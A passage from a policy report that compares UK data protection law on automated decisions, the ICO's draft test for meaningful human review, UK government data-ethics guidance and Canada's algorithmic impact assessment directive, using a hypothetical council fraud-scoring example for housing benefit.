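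The intelligence services have the weakest test. Their restrictions apply only to "entirely" automated decisions, meaning those in which no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. If an officer could intervene but never does, the restrictions do not apply.

### The regulator's test for meaningful involvement

The statute does not define "meaningful" human involvement, so organisations depend on the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 to judge how much is enough. According to the draft, the rules apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and no human is meaningfully involved. If a decision affects some people seriously and others hardly at all, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone unless the organisation is confident it can tell the two groups apart.

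The draft gives five criteria for the third condition. The table applies them to the approval set-up, in which one council official clears 400 fraud flags in a day.

| What the reviewer should do or have | The official with 63 seconds per claim |
|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome | Met, because payment continues until the official presses the button |
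| Be able to influence the outcome | Met, if the screen offers a way to release the claim |
| Have discretion and authority to change the decision | Met on paper, but doubtful if managers question every release |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Not met if nobody has told the official how often flags are wrong |
| Take into account the relevant data and factors | Almost certainly not met in 63 seconds |

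The ICO does not say how many of the criteria a reviewer has to meet, and it calls the list non-exhaustive. It also introduces the list with "should". Rijo explains that the ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. The draft uses "must" for the general principle that involvement has to be active and more than a token gesture, and for when that involvement takes place. An organisation whose reviewers missed one criterion could therefore argue that they were still meaningfully involved, but that argument would be weak for an official who fails the last two, like the one in the table.

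The human has to act before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the human can still change the result. If the council sent out its suspension letters on Monday and an official reviewed the files on Tuesday, the review would come too late, even if no payment had fallen due in between. For the same reason, the system's designers do not count as the human involved. Spot checks do not meet the criteria, because the criteria apply to each decision separately, but the council can still use spot checks to monitor quality.

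Meeting the criteria takes staff time. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, reviewing all 400 flags would take one official 100 hours, or about 14 working days. If the council instead suspends all 400 payments automatically and 50 claimants ask for a review, the reviews would take 12.5 hours.

Both arrangements are now lawful if benefits law allows the suspensions and the score uses no special category data. The council therefore has a financial reason to choose automatic suspension, which leaves 230 honest claimants without their money. The 63-second approval makes the least sense legally because it takes seven hours of staff time and the council probably still has to give everyone the safeguards.

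### What the safeguards involve

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another chapter of the draft, explains what the council would have to tell those 400 people. The council must explain to each claimant the decision made about them, and a general privacy notice is not enough. It should say which factors contributed to the decision, whether it used profiling, and whether data from another organisation contributed. It must also explain how to challenge the decision, and should do so when it sends the decision out.

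A reviewer who carries out a human intervention after a decision needs much the same authority and training as one involved before it, but should also consider any new evidence the person provides. For the claimant with irregular warehouse shifts, this review may be the first time anyone looks at her payslips.

The council must respond without undue delay and within a month, or within three months if the request is complex. A tenant could fall seriously behind on rent in that time.

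The ICO also recommends that organisations monitor the results of these reviews, since frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system. If all 50 claimants who complained won, the council should suspect that many of the other 350 suspensions were wrong. In the draft, the ICO doesn't tell organisations to reopen the cases of people who did not complain.

### The argument over the change

Ministers considered the old article complicated and wanted to remove obstacles to useful automation while keeping safeguards. *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies* (2026), a later UK government call for evidence, makes a similar point about data law in general, saying that uncertainty about compliance may discourage organisations from adopting AI. The government also wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 economy.

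This argument has some merit. The old Article 22 covered favourable decisions as well as harmful ones, so a council needed an exception even to have software approve simple claims overnight, and few claimants would have welcomed the resulting delay.

Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the bill removed people's protection against solely automated decisions that involved no special category data. Baroness Jones, the minister responsible for the bill in the House of Lords, had presented the clause as a way to "make sure that there is meaningful human involvement". The charity replied that the clause did not ensure this, because it used meaningful involvement to define a solely automated decision but no longer required any for most data.

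The charity is right on this point. A rubber-stamped suspension based on ordinary data, which the old law prohibited unless an exception applied, is now lawful. Under the definition, a council still cannot avoid the safeguards by adding a token approval. But the charity notes that the Department for Work and Pensions has promised to keep a person in its fraud checks, and doing so is now largely a matter of policy.

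The two sides also disagreed about discrimination. The government accepted in its impact assessment that full automation could increase the risk, but relied on the remaining restriction on special category data to reduce it. Public Law Project answered that ordinary data can stand in for sensitive data, as a postcode can for ethnicity, and that nationality is not special category data. Its main British example was the algorithm that lowered the A-level grades of disadvantaged students in 2020 without using sensitive data.

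The example supports the point about proxies, but it is a weaker defence of the old Article 22, which was in force at the time. Ofqual, the exams regulator, maintained that the grades were not automated decisions because teachers and exam board staff were involved. Equality law also still applies to scores that work through proxies, although somebody has to notice the pattern before they can use that law.

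Public Law Project also feared that, with section 14 gone, an authority might publish generic information in an obscure privacy notice and tell the claimant nothing when it took the decision. The ICO's draft rejects the view that this would be enough, and the wording of Article 22C, which refers to decisions "taken in relation to the data subject", supports the ICO. Still, a less explicit duty has replaced the explicit one in section 14, and claimants now depend on the ICO's interpretation of it.

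Clement-Jones (2025), a Liberal Democrat peer who proposed deleting the whole clause, raised the related objection that people who don't know about a decision will find it difficult to challenge. In the same debate, which Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* reproduces, he argued that the bill left individuals to enforce their rights when it should have made companies justify automation. The same criticism applies to councils. A council without an authorising law used to be in breach from the first suspension, even if nobody complained, whereas it can now comply fully while most of its mistakes remain uncorrected.

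The charity's objection to ministers' powers is only partly convincing. It said ministers could redefine meaningful involvement without parliamentary scrutiny, but both Houses must vote on the regulations. However, members cannot amend them, and Parliament very rarely rejects regulations. The charity wanted the Act to require reviewers to have at least the necessary competence, training, authority and understanding of the data. Baroness Jones had herself proposed that minimum for an earlier bill when Labour was in opposition, but the Act does not contain it.

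Public Law Project also warned that ministers could declare that an interim step, such as suspending Universal Credit during a fraud investigation, is not significant. Article 22D may prevent this, because the power it gives ministers covers only decisions with a "similarly significant" effect, not those with a legal effect. Ministers could therefore exempt suspensions only if stopping a payment delays the money without changing the claimant's legal rights.

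### Assisted decisions

Article 22C does not apply when an official is meaningfully involved, so a claimant whose official spent 15 minutes on the file has no right under that article to learn what part the score played or to have someone else look at the case. *The Data Use and Access Bill* (delli Santi, 2025), a briefing for the campaigners Open Rights Group, urged Parliament to extend the rights in Article 22 to partly automated decisions, but Parliament did not. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act should partly fill the same gap once the rules on high-risk systems apply, but Britain has no equivalent.

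In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) looks for a remedy in older public law. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the education secretary ordered a council to go ahead with comprehensive schools because he doubted that it could select grammar school pupils in time. He had not established whether the council could select them without the teachers, who were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, said that a decision-maker had to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

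Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, those steps should include finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable. This applies to the council in the example, where seven in ten flags are wrong. If the council never measured this, its officials were relying on a score without knowing how often it was wrong.

But this is an academic argument about how courts should apply the duty, and the duty itself is modest. Huq explains that a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. He cites the legal scholar Paul Craig, who doubts that this standard is demanding enough where AI is involved. A claimant would also have to bring a judicial review, which is hard for someone who has just lost their housing benefit.

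### Unfinished guidance and the statutory code

In August 2026 Arnold & Porter reported that the ICO had indicated it would publish the final guidance that summer. In its report of 13 November the ICO still described the guidance as forthcoming, and no final version had appeared by early December. Until it publishes one, the ICO is keeping the previous version available, but that version covers the old law, and organisations have only a draft on the current law.

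The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September, with a board instead of a single commissioner. The regulator's role and powers did not change, according to the UK government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Its November report still refers to "ICO positions".

The statutory code will take longer. The ICO promised in its June 2025 AI strategy to publish one within a year, as Pinsent Masons reported at the time. Ministers made the regulations requiring the code, SI 2026/425, only on 16 April 2026, and the regulations took effect on 12 May, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. Arnold & Porter expects the code in 2027, after an independent panel has reviewed it.

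The regulations leave most of the code's content to the ICO. They require the code to cover children's data but do not define AI. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026) summarises a letter to a parliamentary committee in which the minister, Ian Murray, described such codes as "authoritative, non-binding guidance". Courts must still take a code into account, so the five criteria would be more useful to a claimant's lawyer if the ICO moved them from its guidance into the code.

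The code may also have to deal with AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. An agent could collect a claimant's records, choose which ones to include and draft the decision letter. An official who then read the file would see only the evidence the agent had selected, and it is unclear from the five criteria whether that official would have considered "the relevant data". Rijo reports that automated decision-making was one of six themes in the ICO's autumn call for evidence on such agents. Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026).

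Parliament may also have to revisit the legislation. In its call for evidence, which closed in September, the government asked how organisations apply meaningful human involvement, how effective their safeguards are, and what happens when people contest automated decisions. It left open whether "more fundamental reform" was necessary. That month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the existing law "patchy and confused" and recommended an AI bill and a new regulator. The government had two months to respond, but according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed without any commitments.

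## British guidance for government data science, compared with the law

Parliament relaxed the rules on automated decisions while the government was tightening its advice to officials. On 18 December 2025, seven weeks before Articles 22A to 22D took effect, the government told public bodies to avoid fully automated decisions that could significantly affect people. Under the new law, a council may let software suspend housing benefit if the council provides the safeguards, but doing so would go against official ethics guidance.

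British guidance for government data science is soft law, so an official who ignores it does not break any statute. It still has some influence, because a data science team may well read it before anyone consults a lawyer. The government has issued five main texts since 2016. The early ones barely cover individual decisions. The later ones recommend that a person make these decisions, but do not specify how much that person has to do.

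### The 2016 framework

Matt Hancock, the minister for the Cabinet Office, launched the first text, the Cabinet Office's *Data Science Ethical Framework* (2016), in May 2016. Ministers wanted it to give civil servants guidance and "the confidence to innovate with data". techUK, a trade association that attended the launch, listed the framework's six principles. Teams should start with a clear user need and public benefit, use the least intrusive data and tools, build robust models, be alert to public perceptions, be as open and accountable as possible, and keep data secure.

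None of the six principles concerns who makes the final decision. A team building the council's fraud score could have worked through all of them without deciding whether an official would look at a claim before payment stopped.

### What the public thought of automatic suspension

While drafting the framework, the government commissioned Ipsos MORI's *Public dialogue on the ethics of data science in government* (2016), which combined workshops for 88 people with an online survey of 2,003 people aged 16 to 75. Workshop participants broadly agreed that human oversight was essential, though few had a clear idea of what it would look like.

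One experiment in the survey closely resembles the council example. Respondents imagined working on a government project to find benefit fraud by combining people's tax and earnings data with their benefits data. Ipsos MORI split them into five groups of about 400 and gave four of them a warning about the project. The table shows how many in each group were likely to approve the project, defined as a rating of 7 to 10.

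| What the group read about risks | Likely to approve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% |
| Many people may suffer a small harm, such as having their data examined although they are innocent | 40% |
| A few people may suffer a large harm, such as having their benefits paused although they are innocent | 30% |
| Some answers will be wrong, and nobody can tell until someone's benefits have wrongly stopped | 30% |
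| Some answers will be wrong, but no benefits stop until a member of staff has investigated | 41% |

When there was a risk of error, a staff investigation raised approval from 30% to 41%. Given the size of the groups, the margin of error on this 11-point difference is roughly 7 percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The two warnings differed in more than the presence of a person, so it is harder to tell what respondents were reacting to. One group read that mistakes would be discovered only after someone had wrongly lost their payments, and the other read that no payment would stop before the investigation. Respondents may have objected more to the harm than to the automated decision. The results for the other two warnings fit this explanation. Neither mentioned who would decide, but approval was 30% when innocent people might lose payments and 40% when they might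 only have their data examined.

The experiment also can't show that people value a token check, because respondents read that a member of staff would investigate. That fairly describes spending 15 minutes on the claimant's file, but not spending 63 seconds on a score. Even among respondents who read about the investigation, approval was 16 points lower than in the group that read nothing about risks.

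In another part of the survey, respondents chose between hypothetical projects with different features, for purposes such as preventing terrorism, catching fare dodgers and giving careers advice. In every scenario, people were least comfortable with automated decisions that had no human oversight. But they liked having a person who could step in when something went wrong about as much as having a person make the decisions. On this evidence, the public wanted some form of human oversight in 2016, but not necessarily a human in the loop.

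These answers are ten years old. Newer surveys are consistent with them, including the one the ICO quotes, in which 91% of British adults had concerns about decisions without human involvement. The UK Government's (2025) AI Playbook for officials cites another survey, published in December 2023, in which people's comfort with AI depended greatly on the context. That supports Ipsos MORI's warning that its fraud result might not hold for other projects. Neither of the newer findings measures how much a staff investigation adds to approval, so the 11-point difference remains a result for one scenario in 2016.

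Ipsos MORI recommended clarifying the parts of the draft framework on transparency, project outcomes and model robustness. It did not recommend a separate principle on human oversight, and the Cabinet Office did not add one.

### Clarke's critique

Two months after the launch, the Australian privacy consultant and academic Roger Clarke argued that the framework's real purpose was to get projects through (*The Inadequacies of the UK Cabinet Office's Data Science Ethical Framework*, 2016). He pointed out that the Cabinet Office told teams to balance public benefit against risk, but no step in the process required them to do so and then decide whether to go ahead. He thought the guidance was weak enough to look like "a veneer of respectability" for projects that would happen anyway.

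Several of his objections concern oversight. He credited the Cabinet Office with suggesting that people should have a way to challenge incorrect decisions, which for the council would mean reviewing a decision when someone complains. But he found no mention of audit and thought the document overlooked the need for controls. He also found the legal content thin. For example, the document told teams to try to let people see their own data "where possible", although the Data Protection Act of the time already gave people a right to see it.

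Clarke particularly criticised a sentence stating that the Act's exemptions for crime, fraud and national security still applied. He thought projects in these areas need ethical guidance most, because their conclusions are uncertain and a wrongly suspected person can suffer serious consequences. The council's fraud score fits this description well. However, the sentence he criticised refers to exemptions from the Act, so the Cabinet Office may not have meant to exempt fraud projects from its ethical guidance as well.

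Clarke also complained that the Cabinet Office had confused ethics with public opinion. In a later version of the critique, *Inadequacies in the UK's Data Science Ethical Framework*, Raab and Clarke (2016) argued that public opinion cannot override what law or ethics requires. For example, the fraud project in the survey was most popular among people who had read nothing about its risks, but that does not justify a department keeping quiet about them. Even with a staff investigation, only 41% were likely to approve the project, and a department can't decide from opinion alone whether that is enough.

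The critics were less fair about consultation. Clarke wrote that the framework did not seem to have been drafted in consultation with the affected public. But according to the UK Government's *Data dilemmas* (2016), officials had held roundtables that included civil society groups and carried out user research as well as the public dialogue. Still, Ipsos MORI's report came out in the same month as the framework, which left little time to act on it.

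There is little evidence of what the framework changed in practice. The Government Digital Service's *Updating the data science ethical framework* (2017) describes a team in Essex that used the checklist for prototypes on domestic abuse and gang violence. The checklist led the team to discuss bias and to combine its original dataset with other sources. This fits Clarke's view that the process helped teams improve projects without making them ask whether to proceed, but it is a single example chosen by the government.

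Ipsos MORI also asked respondents how they felt about the government having ethical guidelines for data science. Knowing about the guidelines made 36% feel more reassured and 12% feel less reassured, while 42% said it made no difference.

### From project governance to individual decisions, 2018 to 2021

The government replaced the framework in June 2018. According to UKAuthority, a news site on public sector technology, the new Data Ethics Framework had seven principles and came with a workbook in which teams could record their ethical decisions. Such a workbook makes it easier to find out later why a team chose automatic suspension, but it does not steer that choice.

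In September 2020 the UK government rewrote its *Data Ethics Framework* around transparency, accountability and fairness, and asked teams to score their projects from 0 to 5 on each. Oversight in this version mainly means governance of the project. A project scores 0 for accountability if nobody has set up any scrutiny, governance or peer review, and 5 if long-term oversight and public scrutiny are built in. The council could score 5 for accountability with something like a board of senior managers and regular public reports, even if it suspended every flagged payment automatically and no official looked at the claims.

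The 2020 text partly addressed Clarke's main complaint by requiring teams to ask how they would end a project that stopped being ethical, and whether outside experts could challenge it.

The guidance covered the law less well. A legal annex to the UK Government's *Data Ethics Framework*, updated on the same day, does not mention Article 22. It tells teams in general terms to comply with the GDPR and the Data Protection Act, and mentions automated decisions only to warn that they must not lead to discrimination under the Equality Act. The framework's own chapter on legal compliance cites Articles 5, 25, 30 and 35 of the GDPR but also omits Article 22. At the time, Article 22 prohibited automatic suspension unless one of the three exceptions applied, and a data scientist who relied on the annex would not have learned this. The omission is surprising because the government published the annex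 only a month after the dispute over algorithmic A-level grades.

The UK government's *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making* of 2021 filled this gap. It restates Article 22 and its three exceptions, and warns that consent is not a valid basis where one side has much more power than the other. Departments should apply all seven of its points to assisted decisions as well as solely automated ones. The government explains that assisted decisions are more complex and often have more serious implications for citizens.

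Covering assisted decisions helps claimants mainly because the department should then be able to explain in plain English how a system reached the suggestion it gave an official. Article 22C gives claimants no right to this explanation if the official was meaningfully involved in the decision. The 2021 text also recommends formal reviews of each system at least quarterly, and a general presumption that departments publish the algorithms they use for automated decisions.

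The guidance's most demanding requirement is ministerial sign-off, but the wording is confusing. The headline tells departments to assume that a minister should agree "every significant automated decision", which is impossible when there are 400 suspensions a day. More realistically, the explanation underneath requires sign-off for each process or service in which a system makes significant decisions.

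This kind of sign-off makes someone politically responsible for the system. But it happens before any claims arrive, so it doesn't help the claimant whose irregular warehouse shifts produce a misleading score. It also doesn't apply to the council, because the framework is for civil servants and a council has no minister to sign off the system.

### The AI Playbook

The UK Government's AI Playbook of February 2025 expanded earlier guidance on generative AI. The fourth of its ten principles is that officials should have meaningful human control at the right stages. This includes making sure that people validate any high-risk decision that AI influences, so the principle covers decisions an official makes after seeing a score as well as those software makes alone.

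The Playbook is stricter in some chapters than in others. A list of uses to avoid includes fully automated decision-making, but the explanation only advises caution where decisions are significant. The chapter on data protection goes much further, requiring that humans make the decisions in any service affecting a person's legal status or rights, and that AI only support them. The law did not require this even in February 2025. Article 22 had exceptions, which the chapter leaves out, and the Social Security Act 1998 had long let computers make many benefit decisions.

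The Playbook is more useful on what a reviewer should look at. Teams should document the stages at which a person reviews the case and the additional information that person will consider, which for the council might be the claimant's payslips. An official who sees only the score has no additional information, so a team that completed this part honestly would notice that its approval step involved no real review.

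Officials must also give people a clear way to challenge AI decisions, but the government rightly warns in the guidance that this is not enough by itself, because the people affected may not realise that anything has gone wrong.

### The December 2025 instructions

The current general text is the UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*. It requires that people can monitor and influence how a system works, even if the system is fully automated. Where a system includes automated processing, teams should make sure that there is appropriate human oversight, which includes:

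- recording how much of the process is automated and how much people control;
- naming whoever is in charge of oversight and of managing risks, along with their roles;
- not leaving a decision entirely to software if it could significantly affect people, and having a person make the final decision instead;
- having someone check the output of large language models, the type of AI behind most chatbots, for incorrect information and possible bias.

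The first two instructions are easy to verify, because the record and the names either exist or don't. They could also matter a good deal if something went wrong. The council would find it hard to argue that an official had really decided on the suspension if there were a written statement that software controls it and the official only confirms it.

The instruction about the final decision is the strictest rule on human involvement in any of the five texts, at least for general use, but it does not describe what making a decision involves. Elsewhere the government recommends a human in the loop for high-impact uses of AI and says this person or team should be able to identify risks and intervene. It does not specify how much time they need, what they should read, or what happens if they approve everything.

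The government makes a concession for cases where automated decisions are difficult to avoid, and gives chatbots as an example. People can't review every message a chatbot sends, so teams should weigh the risk of wrong or harmful answers against the benefits. If the risk is high, it may be best not to use the system. Otherwise teams can reduce the risk, for example by making it easy to reach a human when the chatbot fails. The Playbook takes a similar approach to chatbots, with thorough testing before launch, regular checks afterwards and a way for users to report problems and prompt a human review.

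This is sensible for most conversations, such as those about office opening hours, because they don't involve a significant decision. The difficult case is when a chatbot wrongly tells someone she doesn't qualify for housing benefit. If she believes it and never applies, she loses the money just as she would after a refusal, but there is no decision for an official to check or for her to contest. Easy access to human staff would help only if she doubted the answer.

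The concession could also extend beyond chatbots, because the government refers to "some AI use cases" without defining them. A council with a large backlog might argue that it can't avoid automation either. The comparison is weak because nobody could read every chatbot message before it goes out, whereas one official could properly review 400 flagged claims in about 14 working days, which is expensive but possible. The text doesn't make this distinction, so a team under pressure would have to make it for itself.

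### Guidance and law side by side

The table compares the guidance, mainly the December 2025 text, with the UK law that has applied since February 2026.

| | Government guidance | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any public sector project that uses data, AI or automated tools, including assisted decisions and effects on groups | Significant, solely automated decisions about individuals |
| What is allowed | Fully automated decisions only if they would not significantly affect people, with a concession for tools such as chatbots | Most significant automated decisions, if the organisation provides four safeguards, with tighter limits for special category data |
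| Test of adequate oversight | Oversight must be "appropriate", and a person must make the final decision | Human involvement must be meaningful in each decision; the regulator's draft gives five criteria |
| Remedy | Teams should let people contest outcomes and seek redress, but a claimant cannot insist on it | The claimant can obtain human intervention, contest the decision, complain to the regulator and seek compensation for damage |
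| Enforcer | Managers and internal reviewers, and ministers for some central government systems | The data protection regulator and the courts |

The guidance covers much more than the law and sets stricter limits on what software may do, but the law is stricter about what counts as human involvement. Claimants can directly use only the law. The two therefore lead to different conclusions about the council's three set-ups.

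Under automatic suspension, the software stops payment on all 400 flagged claims. The guidance is clearly against this, because losing housing benefit significantly affects the claimant and no person makes the final decision. Data protection law now allows it, subject to the safeguards and the limits on special category data. A council that sent the suspension letters without telling people how to get a human review would break the law as well as ignore the guidance.

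In the approval set-up, an official spends 63 seconds on each claim and then presses a button. On a literal reading, this satisfies the December 2025 instruction because a person makes the final decision. The Playbook asks for meaningful control, which suggests that this is not enough, but no text gives a test that the official would clearly fail. Under the law, the official's involvement is probably not meaningful, so the council still owes all 400 claimants the safeguards.

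Like automatic suspension, review on complaint does not meet the December 2025 instruction, because the machine decides first and a person looks only later, if at all. The guidance calls for a way to contest decisions, but only in addition to human decision-making. The law allows review on complaint, provided that the council tells claimants about the decision and how to challenge it.

So a council that wanted to meet the wording of the guidance as cheaply as possible would choose the 63-second approval, which makes the least sense under the law. This approval may also mislead claimants, who could reasonably assume an official had considered their case. An official who spent 15 minutes on each file would satisfy both the guidance and the law, but the guidance gives the council no reason to pay for the extra 93 hours.

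A team that wants a more precise test has to use the ICO's material. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, expects reviewers to have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions. Independence is a useful addition to the five criteria, because an official whose manager questions every released claim lacks it. The toolkit also lists automation bias and hard-to-interpret systems as reasons a review may not be meaningful, while the December 2025 section on human oversight mentions neither.

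The ICO's *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR* tells organisations to identify the step that produces or "overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the person. In the approval set-up, this is almost certainly the score, even though the official acts last. The page predates the change in the law, but adding its test would still improve the government's instruction about the final decision, which is based only on who acts last.

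There is a reasonable case for the government's stricter line on automation. If safeguards depend on complaints, 230 honest claimants are left without their money, whereas requiring a person to decide at least gives someone the chance to notice the mistake. A public body also has more power over a claimant than most companies have over a customer, because the claimant can't get housing benefit from anyone else. Parliament set a legal minimum for every organisation, and the government can expect more of its own officials without contradicting it.

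The instruction is too broad, though, because it covers any outcome that significantly affects people, including good ones. If the Department for Work and Pensions used software to award a benefit in a simple case, as the Social Security Act 1998 may allow, under the guidance a person would still make the final decision, because the award matters a great deal to the claimant. The claimant would gain little from waiting longer for a first payment. Limiting the instruction to refusals, reductions and suspensions would protect the same people with much less delay.

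Outsiders can use the guidance to criticise a department, whatever its legal force. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) assesses two tools against the Playbook's principles, including the one on human control, and then considers human rights, public law, data protection and equality law in a separate part. The separation is correct because a department can fall short of the Playbook without breaking the law.

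### Guidance that describes the old law

Some of the guidance is also out of date. In the 2021 framework, last revised on 29 November 2023, the UK government tells officials that they "must" follow Article 22 and may take significant, solely automated decisions only under its three exceptions. This summary was still accurate in November 2025, when the framework remained online in this form, but it has been wrong since 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22.

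The Playbook was also out of date. In August 2026, six months after the change, the online version still stated that Article 22 "currently prohibits" solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The UK government's December 2025 framework lists the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 among the privacy laws that teams must follow. It avoids the Playbook's error because it does not explain what the Act changed about automated decisions. Advice from outside government also went out of date quickly. Shoosmiths' report for London's councils, dated January 2026, was based on Article 22, which remained in force for only a few more weeks.

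Officials who follow the old wording will usually be more cautious than they need to be. They will look for a law that authorises automatic suspension when they no longer need one, or keep a person in the process when the law does not require it, and claimants are unlikely to object to either.

The old wording is riskier when the software uses sensitive data. Suppose the council's fraud score takes account of disability benefits, and the council finds a law that authorises automatic suspension. According to the summary in the 2021 framework, that authorisation is enough, but Article 22B also requires the decision to serve a substantial public interest unless the claimant has explicitly consented. The council could therefore follow the government's summary and still act unlawfully.

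## Directives and charters in Canada, New Zealand, Australia and the United States

The British government wants a person to make the final decision whenever the outcome could significantly affect someone. Canada's federal government requires this only above a certain level of risk and allows full automation below it. But Canada's rule is firmer than the British guidance because it is an administrative directive that departments must follow. New Zealand relies on a charter that agencies choose to sign, Australia on guidance while the government plans legislation, and the United States on a memorandum from the president's budget office.

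### Canada's directive and what it covers

Canada's rule is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that oversees federal administration, and the Secretariat is the department that supports it. The government launched the directive in March 2019 and required new systems to comply from April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. It amended the directive in 2021, 2023 and most recently on 24 June 2025.

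The directive applies to "administrative decisions", which officials make under legal powers and which affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. A system is covered if it makes such a decision or helps an official make it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as scores, recommendations and summaries shown to an officer, and estimates of the probability of fraud. The council's fraud score would therefore be covered whether the software suspended payments on its own or an official approved each suspension.

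The guide also counts launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, a point that is less clear under the GDPR.

Software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as checking that applicants are at least 18 where the regulations require it, is outside the scope. The ICO's draft guidance in Britain makes a similar exception.

### How the questionnaire produces an impact level

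Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system an impact level from I (little impact) to IV (very high impact). The department fills it in at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* currently divides 65 risk questions into six areas with a combined maximum of 169 points.

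The council would not have to do this, because the directive binds only federal departments. The last column of the table gives invented but plausible scores for a hypothetical federal department that pays the housing benefit and uses the same fraud software.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Fraud software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
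| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 34 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total (raw impact score) | 65 | 169 | 95 |

A score of 95 is 56% of the maximum. Level III runs from 51% to 75%, so a person would have to make the final decision on each suspension.

The department can still lower the score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consulting outsiders, testing data for bias, keeping an audit trail and protecting privacy. If the department earns at least 62 of these points (80%), it deducts 15% from the raw score. The fraud software's score would drop from 95 to about 81 points, or 48%, which falls in Level II, where software may decide alone.

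In an assessment by Public Services and Procurement Canada, a deduction of this size lowered a Level II system's raw score of 54 to a current score of 46. The deduction matters most for systems with raw scores just above the boundary between Levels II and III, roughly 86 to 99 under the current rules.

Rewarding mitigation can be justified, because better data helps every claimant, including those who would never complain, and departments might not do the work without an incentive. But consultation and an audit trail do not make the flags more accurate. In the example, seven in ten flags would still be wrong, and the department would no longer have to have an official check for errors.

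The result also depends on how the department judges its own system. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), eight of the impact questions use a four-step scale, such as from "reversible" to "irreversible". A department that thinks only about the payment could call a suspension reversible because it can pay the arrears later, but a tenant evicted in the meantime would not consider it reversible. If more optimistic answers lowered the raw score by 11 points, the software would fall to Level II without any mitigation.

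The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. This is strange for a risk assessment, because a department that had never looked into a possible harm could score lower than one that had investigated and found it to be serious. One question, for example, is how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone.

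### A real assessment at Level I

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model meant to reduce a backlog of employment insurance recalculations. The department recalculates claims when it receives new information, which creates about 300,000 tasks a year. It trained the model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the claimant's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the cases where the model predicted no change and have officers concentrate on the rest.

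On an earlier version of the questionnaire, the system received 4 points for using personal information, 4 for combining several sources and 4 for connecting to other IT systems. It received only 1 point for its effect on people's economic interests, because the department expected "little to no impact". Its total of 30 put it at Level I.

The department reported that the model identified claims with no change at a rate of 90%. The department described the worst case as closing the file of someone entitled to a higher benefit. If the 90% means that one closed file in ten is wrong, closing 100,000 files would leave about 10,000 people on the wrong benefit rate, some of them underpaid.

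Officers check some claims at random and recalculate others when the claimant asks, so most people get a review only if they ask. At the time, the directive did not require departments to notify people about Level I systems, so an underpaid claimant might have had no reason to ask. But the backlog also harms people who are owed money, and closing the files that probably don't matter lets officers reach those claimants sooner.

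### What each level requires

The table combines the current score bands with the main requirements in the 2023 version of the directive. A deputy head is the most senior civil servant in a department.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Typical effects | Minor, reversible and brief | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | High, ongoing and difficult to reverse | Very high, irreversible and perpetual |
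| Human involvement | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | Human intervention points, and a person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | General explanation published | Individual explanation when a benefit is refused | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Approval | No special approval | No special approval | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

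Reversibility is the best argument for drawing the line between Levels II and III. Reviewing a decision afterwards may be enough if the department can fully undo a mistake. But a successful complaint comes too late for a family that has already lost its home, so someone has to catch that kind of mistake before the decision takes effect.

The upper levels need both intervention points and a final human decision because an official who sees a case only at the end sees it after the software has shaped it. At an earlier intervention point, an official could ask the claimant with irregular shifts for her payslips before anyone considers suspension. The final decision is then based on better evidence, and a named official is responsible for it.

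But the 2023 version does not specify how long the official should spend or what they should read. If an official opened each flag for 63 seconds and pressed a button, a person would have made the final decision. The department would probably fail the separate requirement for intervention points during the process, because nobody would be involved before the button press.

Level II also has safeguards. If the software suspended all 400 payments, the department would have to give each claimant a plain-language explanation and tell them how to challenge the decision. The department would also need an outside review of the system before launch, which is compulsory from Level II upwards (Government of Canada, 2025).

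### The 2025 amendments

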